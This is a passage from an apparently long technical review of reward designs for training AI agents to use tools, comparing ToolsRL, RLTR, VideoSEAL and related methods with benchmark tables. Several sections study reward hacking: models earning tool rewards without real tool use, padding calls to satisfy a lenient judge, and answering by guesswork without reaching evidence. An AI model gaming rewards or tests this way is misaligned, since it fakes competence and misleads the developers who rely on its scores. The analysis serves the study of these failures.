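| Altered only | 79.4 | 4.26 |

The score rose by 12.3 points while the number of calls fell by more than a third. The drop in calls is at first surprising, since the shortcut is to make none. The model that learned the shortcut may never have learned to recognize an upright page, so when it had to answer real questions, it kept rotating pages without knowing when to stop. Dong and colleagues do not test this explanation.

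The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's table labels the scores as accuracy, but its text describes a different measure for this test, which gives partial credit for answers that nearly match the reference text. The 79.4 is also higher than the 77.3 reported for the complete system on the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Rewarding tool use alone therefore does not prevent reward hacking. Some tasks could be solved without the tool, so the model could earn the tool reward without making a call. The orientation check was exact, so this shortcut did not depend on fluent text or a lenient judge.

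Training only on altered pages could in principle teach the model the opposite habit of rotating every page. It would have no reason to leave a page alone until stage 2, where a needless rotation can make the text harder to read.

### Stage 2: ordinary questions

In stage 2, the model gets the question itself, such as what a label says or how many points lie above a line, and has to answer it. The reward is

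$$R_{\text{stage 2}} = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For most questions, the model judge sets $R_{\text{answer}}$ to 1 or 0. For the synthetic charts, $R_{\text{answer}}$ depends on how far the answer is from the correct value, relative to the range of the axis or the total number of points. If the correct value is 26 on an axis that spans 40 units, an answer of 24 is off by 5% of the range, which presumably earns about 0.95.

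The user instruction is the same in both stages: "Think first, call tools if needed, then answer." In stage 1, the system prompt describes only the tools that the task requires, so a model given a sideways page is offered rotation and flipping but not zooming. In stage 2, the prompt describes all of the tools.

Stage 1 therefore teaches the model to operate each tool but not to choose between them. For example, a sideways page with small print requires a rotation and then a zoom, but no stage 1 task offers both tools. In stage 2, the model has to learn such combinations from the answer reward. It also has to learn when a tool is unnecessary, because every task in the final version of stage 1 requires one.

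The model kept calling tools in stage 2, and more often as training went on, even though no part of the reward scored tool calls. The model can again earn the answer reward by guessing in this stage, so the design depends on stage 1 having made tool use the better way to earn it.

### Training set-up

Dong and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and did not first fine-tune it on example trajectories. The main settings were the same in both stages:

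| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trajectories per input | 16 |
| Training steps | 200 per stage |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Tool turns per trajectory | Up to 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Hardware | 32 H200 GPUs |

If the batch size counts questions, each stage covers 51,200 questions, or about 820,000 trajectories. Stage 1 draws on up to 23,000 examples, so it would use each one at least twice on average. Stage 2 adds 4,000 questions from ChartQA and ArxivQA, two datasets of charts and scientific figures. Dong and colleagues left these questions out of stage 1 because the questions had no correct tool use to compare with.

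They also trained without a KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. Without it, the stage 2 objective has no term that preserves what the model learned in stage 1. If guessing started to get more reward than using tools, the model could gradually stop using tools, and only the small learning rate and the cap on each update would slow this change.

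### A first stage without labels

Labels such as boxes, rotations and chart positions are easy to get for the tools that Dong and colleagues chose, but may not be for other tools. Helm and Gurevych say that making such labels by hand is tedious, especially in more complex environments, and propose a first stage that doesn't need them.

Their method starts from trajectories in which the model zoomed and then answered correctly. It treats the crop as probably good and generates a worse one near it. It then computes how likely the model's subsequent text is after each crop. If the text is more likely after the original crop, the model was probably using what that crop showed, and the trajectory earns a bonus. During training, the method moves the worse crop closer to the original, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

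After this stage, Helm and Gurevych continued with ordinary reinforcement learning and reached an average accuracy of 77.1% on four benchmarks. When the first stage instead gave a flat bonus for zooming before a correct answer, the average was 75.9%. The gap is small, but it suggests that a first stage can reward something more specific than calling the tool, even without labels for the correct region.

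Like DeepEyes but unlike ToolsRL's stage 1, this method gives its bonus only when the final answer is correct. Stage 1 can reward a good crop without a correct answer because the dataset contains the target's position.

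## ToolsRL: what the experiments show

Dong and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several different rewards. One version received the tool scores and the answer reward together from the start, while the full system received the tool scores first and then the answer reward. Comparing the two shows what training in stages adds.

### One stage against two

| Training reward | DocVQA-RF | InfoVQA-RF | InfoVQA-Res | VisualProbe |
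|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 28.4 |
| Answer only | 62.6 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 41.9 |
| Answer plus DeepEyes-style bonus | 71.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 |
| Answer and tool scores, one stage | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| Tool scores, then answer, two stages | 77.3 | 61.4 | 71.0 | 46.5 |

DocVQA-RF tests models on rotated and flipped document pages, and InfoVQA-RF does the same with infographics. For InfoVQA-Res, Dong and colleagues shrank large infographics to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which makes small text hard to read. VisualProbe consists of questions about details in high-resolution images.

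Training in two stages produced higher scores than training in one on nine of eleven tests, and scores at most 0.3 points lower on the other two. The two-stage model scored 19.2 points higher on rotated documents, 15.3 points higher on shrunken infographics and 5.1 points higher on VisualProbe.

The one-stage version also scored lower than the answer-only version on nine of the eleven tests. Tool scores therefore mostly lowered accuracy when they were added to the answer score, but mostly raised it when they had their own training stage. This is the study's most direct evidence for staging, because the one-stage and staged versions used the same tool scores.

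The one-stage result counts against only the particular sum of rewards Dong and colleagues used. They don't give the weight of the tool scores in that sum or report trying other weights. One of the two tool scores also depends on which image the model names in its reply, and they don't explain how a model would name an image while answering an ordinary question.

The DeepEyes-style bonus, which rewards using a tool before a correct answer, came closest to the full system on rotated documents, finishing 6.2 points behind. The published DeepEyes model scored 61.3 on the same test, 16 points behind the full system, but it can only zoom and cannot rotate pages. Most of that larger gap therefore reflects the tools and the training data, not the reward. Results with the bonus were also erratic. On HR-Bench 4K questions about a single object, the model trained with it scored 84.3, against 92.2 for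 the model trained with the answer reward alone.

### Training length and the two halves of the tool reward

The full system may have had twice as much training as the versions it beat. It trained for 400 steps, 200 in each stage. Dong and colleagues don't state the totals for the other versions, but in the supplement they describe stage 1 as "the only difference" between the full system and the versions with an answer reward or a DeepEyes-style bonus, which implies 200 steps for those. They don't report an answer-only run of 400 steps, which would show how much the extra training contributes.

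Two other versions partly fill this gap. Both were trained in two stages, but each used only half of the stage 1 tool reward. One used the global score (for the best image), and the other used the answer-conditioned score (for the image the model names).

| Stage 1 tool reward | DocVQA-RF | InfoVQA-Res | CharXiv | ChartQA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global score only | 60.3 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 40.4 |
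| Answer-conditioned score only | 65.4 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 |
| Both | 77.3 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 38.8 |

On rotated documents, the model trained with only the answer reward scored 62.6. The global-only version scored lower, and the answer-conditioned version scored only 2.8 points higher. If both versions also trained for 400 steps, extra training alone can't explain the full system's score of 77.3. Staging alone can't explain it either, because both versions also had a separate tool stage, so the gain depends on what that stage rewards.

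In stage 1, the global-only model made many redundant calls, while the answer-conditioned model made few. A small calculation shows why. If each crop has a 30% chance of hitting the target, the chance that at least one hits it is 30% with one crop, 83% with five and 97% with ten. The global score therefore rewards using every turn. Under the answer-conditioned score, another crop helps only if the model can tell that it is better than the earlier ones, so a model that can't yet do this gains little from more calls. The model trained with both scores made more calls than the answer-conditioned model but fewer than the global-only model.

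The global-only version did best on the two chart tests, CharXiv and ChartQA-Pro. Dong and colleagues conclude that the global score mainly helps with charts, but the global-only version beat the full system by only 0.6 points on CharXiv and 1.6 points on ChartQA-Pro.

Other experiments varied the scoring of individual tools. Lowering the penalty for extra background in a crop raised the VisualProbe score from 42.9 to 46.3 and the average number of calls from 2.1 to 3.2. Giving partial credit for near misses in drawing raised the ChartQA-Pro score from 37.9 to 39.1, and the model marked points more often, from 0.23 to 0.64 times per sample. Neither change mattered as much as removing upright pages from the stage 1 data.

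### Why altered images gain most

A model can often answer from an upright, legible image without a tool, so better tool use adds little. When the page is sideways or the text is tiny, guessing from the original image is much less reliable, and the right tool call can turn a wrong answer into a right one. This would explain why two-stage training beat training on the answer reward alone by 14.7 points on DocVQA-RF and 10.8 on InfoVQA-Res, but by an average of only 1.4 on the other nine tests.

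The exception is InfoVQA-RF, where two stages added only 1.4 points even though its images are altered in exactly the same way as those in DocVQA-RF. One reason is that the alterations had lowered the base model's score less on InfoVQA. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scores 87.6 on ordinary DocVQA and 72.3 on ordinary InfoVQA. Rotating and flipping the images therefore lowered its score by roughly 37 points on documents and 19 on infographics.

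Training with the answer reward alone recovered about a third of the loss on both tests. Two-stage training recovered 72% on documents but only 41% on infographics. These shares are rough, because the two groups may have scored answers differently, but the gap between documents and infographics is large. A likely reason is that all 3,000 pages used to teach rotation came from DocVQA, so the model may have learned more about what upright documents look like than about upright infographics.

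Dong and colleagues also applied the same quarter turns, half turns and flips, in the same proportions, to the training and test images. This favours ToolsRL over outside systems, but it doesn't favour two-stage training over the answer-only version, which trained on the same pages. Mini-o3, an outside system that can only zoom, scored 31.3 on InfoVQA-RF, well below the untrained base model. The tests don't show how ToolsRL would handle a page photographed at a slight angle.

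Adding tools does little to improve accuracy on images that don't require them. On medical images, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) compared a model that could only zoom with retrained versions that could also rotate, point, measure and locate objects. Accuracy changed by less than one point in all four comparisons.

### Where other methods score higher

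| Test | ToolsRL | Higher score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench 4K, single object | 91.2 | 92.2 | Answer reward only |
| TableVQA | 70.2 | 70.6 | Answer reward only |
| CharXiv | 43.5 | 44.1 | Global score only in stage 1 |
| ChartQA-Pro | 38.8 | 40.4 | Global score only in stage 1 |
| HR-Bench 4K, all questions | 75.9 | 77.5 | Mini-o3 |
| VisualProbe | 46.5 | 55.1 | Mini-o3 |

Only the last gap is large. Mini-o3 learned from example trajectories before reinforcement learning, and it averages 5.5 calls per question against 3.4 for ToolsRL. Mini-o3's developers also created VisualProbe, but ToolsRL trained on 8,000 VisualProbe examples, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to explain ToolsRL's lower score. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning may work better for long searches through large images.

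The other gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and so are several of ToolsRL's leads. For instance, ToolsRL leads DeepEyes by 2.7 points on the V* test, but a score of 92.5 on the test's 191 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

Results also vary between training runs, and Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The paper does give two different values for each of three results from what looks like the full system: 46.5 and 46.3 on VisualProbe, 38.8 and 39.1 on ChartQA-Pro, and 77.3 and 79.4 on DocVQA-RF. If these come from separate runs, a two-point difference between methods means little, but the gains of more than ten points on DocVQA-RF and InfoVQA-Res would still be meaningful.

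Those two gains were also measured without a model judge. On most of the tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B graded the answers both in training and in testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would look more accurate than it was. DocVQA-RF, InfoVQA-RF and InfoVQA-Res are instead scored by comparing the answer directly with the reference text.

All of these results come from one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A larger model might use the tools well without a tool stage, or read sideways text without rotating it, and staging would then help less.

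### Tool calls after the tool reward ends

With the answer reward alone, the model made about one tool call per sample throughout training. The DeepEyes-style bonus raised this only modestly. After stage 1, the two-stage model made three to five calls per sample, although stage 2 did not reward calls. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence of a persistent habit rather than short-lived reward hacking.

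The habit of using tools lasted for 200 steps, whereas Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, saw tool use nearly disappear within 32 steps in experiments with the same base model. They first taught the model to zoom and run code by having it imitate example trajectories, using three training sets that differed in how many calls each tool-using example contained. They then trained the three resulting models with the same answer-only reward. They also tested each model with its tools switched off.

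| Calls per example | Questions with a tool call, before → after | Effect of tools on accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| 2–3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The model that had seen the most calls stopped calling almost entirely. To explain this, Hu, Lee and colleagues analyse an idealized version of answer-only training on a single question. Let $I$ be the share of trajectories that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those trajectories, and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. Then

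$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

If half of the trajectories use a tool, and those trajectories are right 80% of the time and the others 60%, then $I$ rises at a rate of 0.05. If the accuracies are swapped, $I$ falls at the same rate. How often the model used tools at the start affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

On this account, tool use survived in ToolsRL because stage 1 had taught the model to make useful calls. But 200 steps are too few to show whether the model would keep using tools, because with more training it might learn to read sideways text directly. Trajectories without a rotation would then be as accurate as those with one, and the reward would no longer favour rotating the page. Dong and colleagues don't report accuracy with and without tool calls, so there is no way to tell how close the model was to that point.

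Frequent calls also aren't necessarily useful. In the first row of the table, the model ended up calling a tool on three quarters of the questions, yet it was no more accurate with tools than without them. Cui and colleagues cite two audits with similar findings. MED found that tool training improves models mainly by strengthening their own abilities and reducing the harm done by bad calls. CauAudit found that many calls have little influence on the final answer.

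Hu, Lee and colleagues also selected a small subset of the examples with four or more tool calls, favouring those with the most reasoning before each call. After the same reinforcement learning, access to tools raised the model's accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. But the model used a tool on only 0.6% of ChartQA questions, down from 2.2%.

ToolsRL appears to make many unnecessary calls. On the two tests with rotated and flipped images, two thirds of its calls were rotations or flips. At the 4.26 calls per page reported for rotated documents, that comes to about 2.8 rotations or flips per page. One call can correct any altered page, and 30% of the pages need no correction, so a model that recognized orientations reliably would average 0.7. ToolsRL therefore seems to find the right orientation partly by trial and error.

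Dong and colleagues also report that 82% to 99% of cases mix several tools, which they take as a sign of flexible use. This is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. On the spatial tests, only 10.2% of calls used a tool other than zoom. For 82% of cases to include such a call, the model would have to average at least eight calls per case, but it averaged 3.2 on VisualProbe. The reported figure may count cases with several calls, even if they all use the same tool.

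The best evidence that ToolsRL benefits from its tool calls is its 14.7-point lead on rotated documents over the answer-only version, which had the same tools but used them less. A test with the tools switched off would measure the benefit directly, but none is available.

### Later work

By October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of ToolsRL. Cui and colleagues come closest to a critique, although they don't test ToolsRL itself. They argue that rewards tied to tool calls distort training and can push a model towards calling tools almost always or almost never. They propose rewarding only correct answers and choosing the training questions more carefully.

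The method selects training questions by stopping the model partway through each one and letting it continue four times with a tool's result and four times without. If the result raises the success rate by at least half, the question counts as repairable, meaning the model was failing for lack of visual evidence. Training then draws most heavily on questions where tool results change the outcome, including some where they do harm. With the same base model as ToolsRL, this method beat ordinary answer-only training on the same data on all twelve accuracy tests, by up to 6.9 points.

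The method shows that a model can learn better tool use without any score for its calls. ToolsRL may therefore benefit less from scoring the calls than from practising on tasks that require them. Practice can't be the whole explanation, though, because the answer-only version of ToolsRL also trained on rotated pages and still ended far behind the full version on them. The objection about distorted training applies only to stage 1, because stage 2 rewards only the answer and its format.

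## RLTR and VideoSEAL: separating the tool planner from the answer

ToolsRL teaches one model to use tools and then to answer, so the second stage can undo part of what the model learned in the first. Dividing the work between two models avoids this. A planner makes the tool calls, a writer turns the results into an answer, and training changes only the planner.

Li and colleagues at Tencent published RLTR (reinforcement learning with tool-use rewards) in August 2025. They wanted to train on the questions that an industrial product receives, but they estimate that only about 1% of these have a verifiable answer. RLTR therefore scores only the planner's tool calls, not the final answer.

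### How RLTR scores the calls

The planner has a search engine for Chinese-language queries and a code tool that turns a plain-language request into Python and runs it. When the planner has enough information, it writes the marker that would open an answer, which ends its trajectory. The writer then receives the planner's calls and their results. In the experiments, the writer is an unmodified Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

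Training begins with imitation. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produces several trajectories per question and selects the best, and the planner learns to reproduce the calls in them. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the trajectory is malformed} \\ R_{\text{comp}} + R_{\text{repeat}} + R_{\text{error}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i, \qquad R_{\text{repeat}} = -\lambda\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}[a_t = a_{t-1}], \qquad R_{\text{error}} = -\mu\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}[a_t \notin A_t^*]$$

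The main term is completeness, $R_{\text{comp}}$. A model judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the question, the list of tools and the trajectory, then outputs a verdict $\gamma_i$, which is 1 if the calls gathered enough to answer the question and 0 if a call is missing. The judge does this $N$ times for each trajectory, and the reward uses the average verdict. Of the other two terms, one subtracts $\lambda$ for each call that repeats the one just before it, and the other subtracts $\mu$ for each call outside $A_t^*$, the set of acceptable calls at that step.

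Suppose the question is how many days remain until the next Summer Olympics. The planner searches for the date and learns that the Games open on 14 July 2028. If it stops there, the calls are incomplete because it hasn't counted the days. If it then uses the code tool to count them, the calls are complete. With $N = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ (Li and colleagues don't report the values they used), four favourable verdicts and one repeated search would give a reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

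The planner can avoid the repetition penalty by rewording a search or making another call between two identical ones, and the reward does not otherwise penalize needless calls. The number of calls rose during training, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the planner gathers more complete information. But the judge checks only for missing calls, so the planner also has little incentive to stop early.

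### Results against end-to-end training

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same models end to end, so that one model made the tool calls and wrote the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The completeness columns cover about 500 questions from Tencent's own data, divided into normal and hard. The last column gives the percentage of the system's answers that matched the reference answers on 855 questions from ChineseSimpleQA, a public dataset.

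| Training | Completeness, normal | Completeness, hard | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Imitation of calls and answers | 66.0 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Imitation of calls only | 67.2 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| End to end, answer reward | 69.6 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| End to end, combined reward | 75.8 | not reported | 47.6 |
| RLTR | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 |

RLTR beats end-to-end training on the answer reward by 13.1 and 10.1 points on completeness, but RLTR also trains for completeness. The test used a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, which comes from the same family as the training judge and may make the same errors. Answer matching is more independent evidence because the reference answers don't depend on a judgment of the tool calls. RLTR leads by 6.4 points on that measure, and the standard error for a difference on a test of this size is about 2.4 points. The lead is similar with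 the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 45.6 to 40.0.

The model trained to imitate only tool calls already led by 3.0 points before reinforcement learning, nearly half of its final 6.4-point lead. RLTR's tool reward then raised its score by 7.2 points, while the answer reward raised the other model's by 3.8.

The comparison also changes which model writes the final answer. The end-to-end model writes it after training has altered its weights, while RLTR uses an unmodified model. If training on answers made the end-to-end model worse at writing them, RLTR would score higher even if the two planners were equally good. Li and colleagues do not test both planners with the same answer-writing model.

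RLTR's scores also depend on the training algorithm. Its scores in the table come from PPO, an older algorithm that uses the second network that GRPO dropped. With GRPO, RLTR reached 76.4 and 49.3 on completeness and 47.4 on matching answers. The answer-matching score is only 2.2 points above the end-to-end baseline, which is within the margin of error. Li and colleagues ran the baseline only with PPO, so its performance with GRPO is unknown.

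The November 2025 conference version of Li and colleagues' paper adds the combined reward, which weights the tool and answer scores equally. They chose the weights by performance on validation questions. Adding tool scores to the answer reward improved both results, but it still fell short of RLTR. In ToolsRL's one-stage experiment, the same addition mostly lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the two scores are hard to balance because they overlap, since a good answer already depends on good tool calls. The change of writer may again explain part of the gap with RLTR.

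RLTR's 8-billion-parameter planner also beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, by 51.6 to 49.5. This comparison favours the small model because Li and colleagues had removed every question that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B could answer without tools.

### What the 925 labels measure

In one of the paper's examples, a completeness judge catches an error that an answer judge misses. A user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai, but the model looks up only Beijing and invents a typical range for Shanghai. The answer judge, which has no reference answer, accepts the result. The completeness judge rejects the trajectory because the Shanghai search is missing.

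To test this more broadly, Li and colleagues took 925 trajectories from planners that had finished only the imitation phase. An unmodified Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and people labelled the results. Qwen3-235B judged the tool calls for completeness and, separately, the answers for correctness. Its completeness verdicts agreed with the human labels 74.6% of the time, and its correctness verdicts 65.3%.

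The paper says people annotated the trajectories and their answers "for correctness", apparently with one label per pair, but it is unclear whether that label marks a correct answer or a sound trajectory. If it marks a correct answer, the result is striking, because the calls predicted correctness better than the answer itself did. If it marks a sound trajectory, the completeness judge had an easier task, because its question was closer to the one people answered.

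Li and colleagues don't give the share of positive labels either, but their other numbers limit what it could be. They report F1, which is $2TP/(2TP + \text{mistakes})$, where $TP$ is the number of positively labelled trajectories that the judge accepted. The completeness judge made 235 mistakes and had an F1 of 0.846, so $TP$ must be about 647. The same calculation works for the answer judge, assuming that F1 treats a positive label as the target in both cases.

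| | Completeness judge | Answer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label, accepted | about 647 | about 513 |
| Negative label, rejected | about 43 | about 91 |
| Mistakes | 235 | 321 |

At least 647 labels were therefore positive and at least 91 were negative, so the positive share was between 70% and 90%. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people at least 70% of the time, which is more often than the answer judge did and possibly more often than the completeness judge did.

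The completeness judge did better overall because it accepted more of the positively labelled trajectories. It was worse at rejecting the negatively labelled ones and accepted more than half of them. If the labels describe answers, some of these acceptances may have been right, because the tool calls could have been complete even though the model that wrote the answer made a mistake. If the labels describe tool use, the judge often rewards inadequate tool use. RLTR also trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge, but Li and colleagues do not report how well that judge agrees with people.

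### Whether the writer can use what the planner finds

A planner that never learns from answers might gather material that looks complete to a judge but the writer cannot use. RLTR's higher match score is some evidence against this, but RLTR and the baseline used different writers.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) ran the missing test with a related system for writing long research reports. Its planner draws up a graph of searches and intermediate summaries, then revises it once after seeing the search results. The planner's reward depends only on the plan. Before training, a stronger model listed the points that a good report on each question should cover, and the reward measures how closely the plan matches those points in meaning. The reward also favours varied searches and evidence that feeds several parts of the report, and it is zero if the graph is invalid.

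Hussain and colleagues gave plans from four planners to the same writer, GPT-4.1, and scored the reports on three benchmarks.

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Trained with the writer on the final answer's score | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Trained on plan rewards only | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

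Of the three trained planners, the one trained only on plans produced the most useful material for a writer it had not been trained with. This is good evidence that a planner can be trained without an answer reward. But the list of points gave the planner a lot of information about what a report needs, and RLTR's judge has no such list. The benchmarks also grade reports largely by coverage of similar lists, which may favour the plan-only reward.

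Another way to make the planner's material useful is to reward it for the answer that a fixed writer produces. Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, trained a 7-billion-parameter planner this way, with an unmodified 32-billion-parameter model as the writer. With $S = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + S(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(S(a_I),\, S(a_R)\big)$$

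Here $a$ is the writer's answer after the planner's searches, $a_I$ is its answer without any search, and $a_R$ is its answer after a single standard search. The planner's reward is 1.5 if only $a$ is right, 1 if $a$ and at least one of the others are right, 0.5 if all three are wrong, and 0 if $a$ is wrong but at least one of the others is right. The writer also grades the search plan, which adds at most 0.5 to the reward.

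The system answered 59.7% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets. Without the grade for the plan, the average fell only to 58.8%. The grade raised accuracy by up to 4.0 points on questions that need several steps and lowered it by up to 1.7 points on simpler ones. A planner can therefore learn most of what it needs from the reward for correct answers, as long as the writer is kept fixed during training. Whether to split the model in two is a separate choice from whether to split the reward.

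Mei and colleagues tried a simpler method that rewarded the planner for right answers without subtracting what the writer could achieve on its own. The average score fell to 50.6%, below the 54.7% of an untrained planner. On multi-step questions, the scores were close to those of a version that always searched exactly once, so the planner trained with the simpler method had probably stopped making follow-up searches.

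### VideoSEAL's diagnosis

*VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies question answering on long videos, where the relevant scene may last seconds in an hour of footage. Existing systems usually use one policy both to search the video and to answer the question. Qiu and colleagues found that such a policy often answers correctly without finding the scene, and they trace this to two kinds of pressure.

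Reward pressure arises in training because an answer reward also reinforces lucky guesses. Qiu and colleagues trained two agents on videos in which people had marked the relevant time spans. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of trajectories that reached a marked span rose much more slowly.

Prompt pressure arises during use, as search results make the context long and cluttered and the policy falls back on what sounds plausible. In two existing agents, a model judge found that longer trajectories supported their answers less often, even though the agents reached the relevant scenes at least as often. This evidence is weaker because harder questions take more steps, so difficulty could cause both the length and the poor support.

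### Who may answer, and when

VideoSEAL divides the work between a planner, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and an inspector, a frozen vision-language model. The planner works from captions of 16-second clips rather than the video itself. At each turn, it either searches the captions or sends time spans to the inspector.

The inspector looks at frames from those spans and decides whether they are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers and the search ends. Otherwise, it reports what is missing and suggests what to search for. Under its instructions, it must answer only if it is at least 95% confident, except when the question names the time range, in which case it must choose an option.

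In one example, the question is about the weather after a certain event. The planner first sends a span from minute 50, which shows no clear weather, and the inspector refuses to answer. The planner then changes its search and finds the right event around minute 27, where the inspector sees snow.

The planner has 16 turns. If it runs out before sending its latest spans to the inspector, the system sends the inspector every span retrieved so far, or the whole video if there are none, for one last attempt. If the inspector still refuses, the system reports that it found no evidence. RLTR's writer has no comparable way to refuse, so if the planner stops after looking up only Beijing, the writer still has to say something about Shanghai.

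The planner and inspector are less isolated than the main description suggests. Qiu and colleagues say the inspector sees only the question and the video frames, but the prompts in their appendix have the planner add a note on why it chose the spans and what to look for. That note could reveal the planner's guess about the answer.

### How much the separation adds

VideoSEAL separates the models but not the rewards. Its planner still learns from whether the final answer is right. In one version, Qiu and colleagues multiply this answer reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the spans overlap the marked evidence:

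$$R_{\text{evd}} = R_{\text{ans}} \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{best overlap}}{0.05}\right)$$

Overlap is the time two spans share, divided by the total time they cover. If the best overlap is 0.03 and the answer is right, the reward is 0.6. As with the DeepEyes bonus, finding the right scene adds nothing to the reward if the answer is wrong.

Qiu and colleagues tested both rewards with and without the separation, using the same planner, inspector and search tools. Without the separation, the planner could still consult the inspector but decided itself when to stop and what to answer. The last two columns split accuracy on LVBench, a benchmark whose videos average over an hour, by whether the agent had reached the marked evidence. These figures are calculated from the accuracies and the shares of unsupported answers that Qiu and colleagues report.

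| Who answers | Reward | Accuracy | Right, evidence reached | Right, evidence not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Answer only | 48.2 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| Planner | Answer × overlap | 50.2 | 28.5 | 21.7 |
| Inspector | Answer only | 54.1 | 31.3 | 22.8 |
| Inspector | Answer × overlap | 55.1 | 32.7 | 22.4 |

Letting the inspector decide the final answer raises accuracy by 5.9 points with the answer-only reward and by 4.9 with the other reward. Changing the reward adds at most 2.0 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the separation drives the improvement, and the table supports this for accuracy.

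With the answer-only reward, the separation increased correct answers backed by evidence by 6.4 points but reduced correct answers without evidence by only 0.5 points. The overlap reward without separation reduced correct answers without evidence by 1.6 points. Even in the full system, about four in ten correct answers came from trajectories that never reached the marked evidence.

This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' claim that their design eliminates the cheating caused by reward pressure. They base the claim on training curves in which accuracy and the share of trajectories that reach the evidence stay about two percentage points apart. But the two percentages can be close even if many correct answers come from trajectories that never reached the evidence. In the final test, accuracy was 55.1% and 52.8% of trajectories reached the evidence, yet the system was right on about 47% of the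 questions for which it had not reached the evidence.

A model judge found that 11% of VideoSEAL's correct answers lacked support in the trajectory, compared with 38% for the best of six earlier agents. This result is more favourable than the time-based measure, and part of the difference may be because the marked spans leave out other scenes that also answer the question. Qiu and colleagues did not report the judge's results for their system without the separation, so the 11% does not show what the separation contributed.

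Part of the accuracy gain may also come from having a model that has just looked at the video frames give the answer, instead of a language model that has only read text. Later tests suggest that the inspector's visual ability is the main limit on accuracy. Replacing the inspector with Gemini 3 Flash raised accuracy from 55.1% to 69.9%, whereas using the same model as the planner raised it only to 59.4%.

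### When the inspector is wrong

The design depends on an inspector that refuses to answer when the evidence is missing. To test for this behavior, Qiu and colleagues showed two inspectors 16-second clips, some from the marked evidence and some from elsewhere in the same video.

| Inspector | Clip | Answered | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elsewhere | 24.2% | 61.1% |
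| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Marked evidence | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Elsewhere | 14.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Marked evidence | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the inspector in the main benchmark tests, answered from about one irrelevant clip in four. Repeated attempts raise the risk of a wrong answer, because the search ends as soon as the inspector answers. If the errors were independent, the inspector would answer from at least one of five irrelevant clips 75% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since an inspector that rejects one irrelevant clip is likely to reject the next for the same question. In one failure that Qiu and colleagues describe, the planner searched the wrong part of the video, and the inspector gave a wrong answer with 95% confidence based on seasonal cues there.

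Training used Qwen3-VL-8B, the stricter inspector. With this inspector, the final answer is right about 62% of the time when the planner sends a clip of the evidence, and about 8% of the time when it sends an irrelevant clip. A planner that finds the right scene is therefore roughly eight times as likely to earn the answer reward, even though that reward doesn't measure the search itself. An inspector that guessed more freely would reduce this advantage and weaken the planner's incentive to search well.

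## FaithEyes and OpenReward: paying for good tool calls when the answer is wrong

The DeepEyes bonus and VideoSEAL's overlap reward give no credit for tool use when the final answer is wrong. An independent tool reward credits a good call whether or not the answer is right. FaithEyes and OpenReward each tested both arrangements on their own models and reached opposite conclusions. FaithEyes, which answers questions about images, found that making the tool reward conditional on a correct answer made the model stop calling its tool. OpenReward, which judges long written answers, found that removing that condition made the model search too much.

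### Decorative tool calls

A gated bonus like the one in DeepEyes gives the same reward to any tool call that accompanies a correct answer. A model that can guess the answer from the whole image can therefore get the bonus by cropping any part of it, and researchers call such crops decorative.

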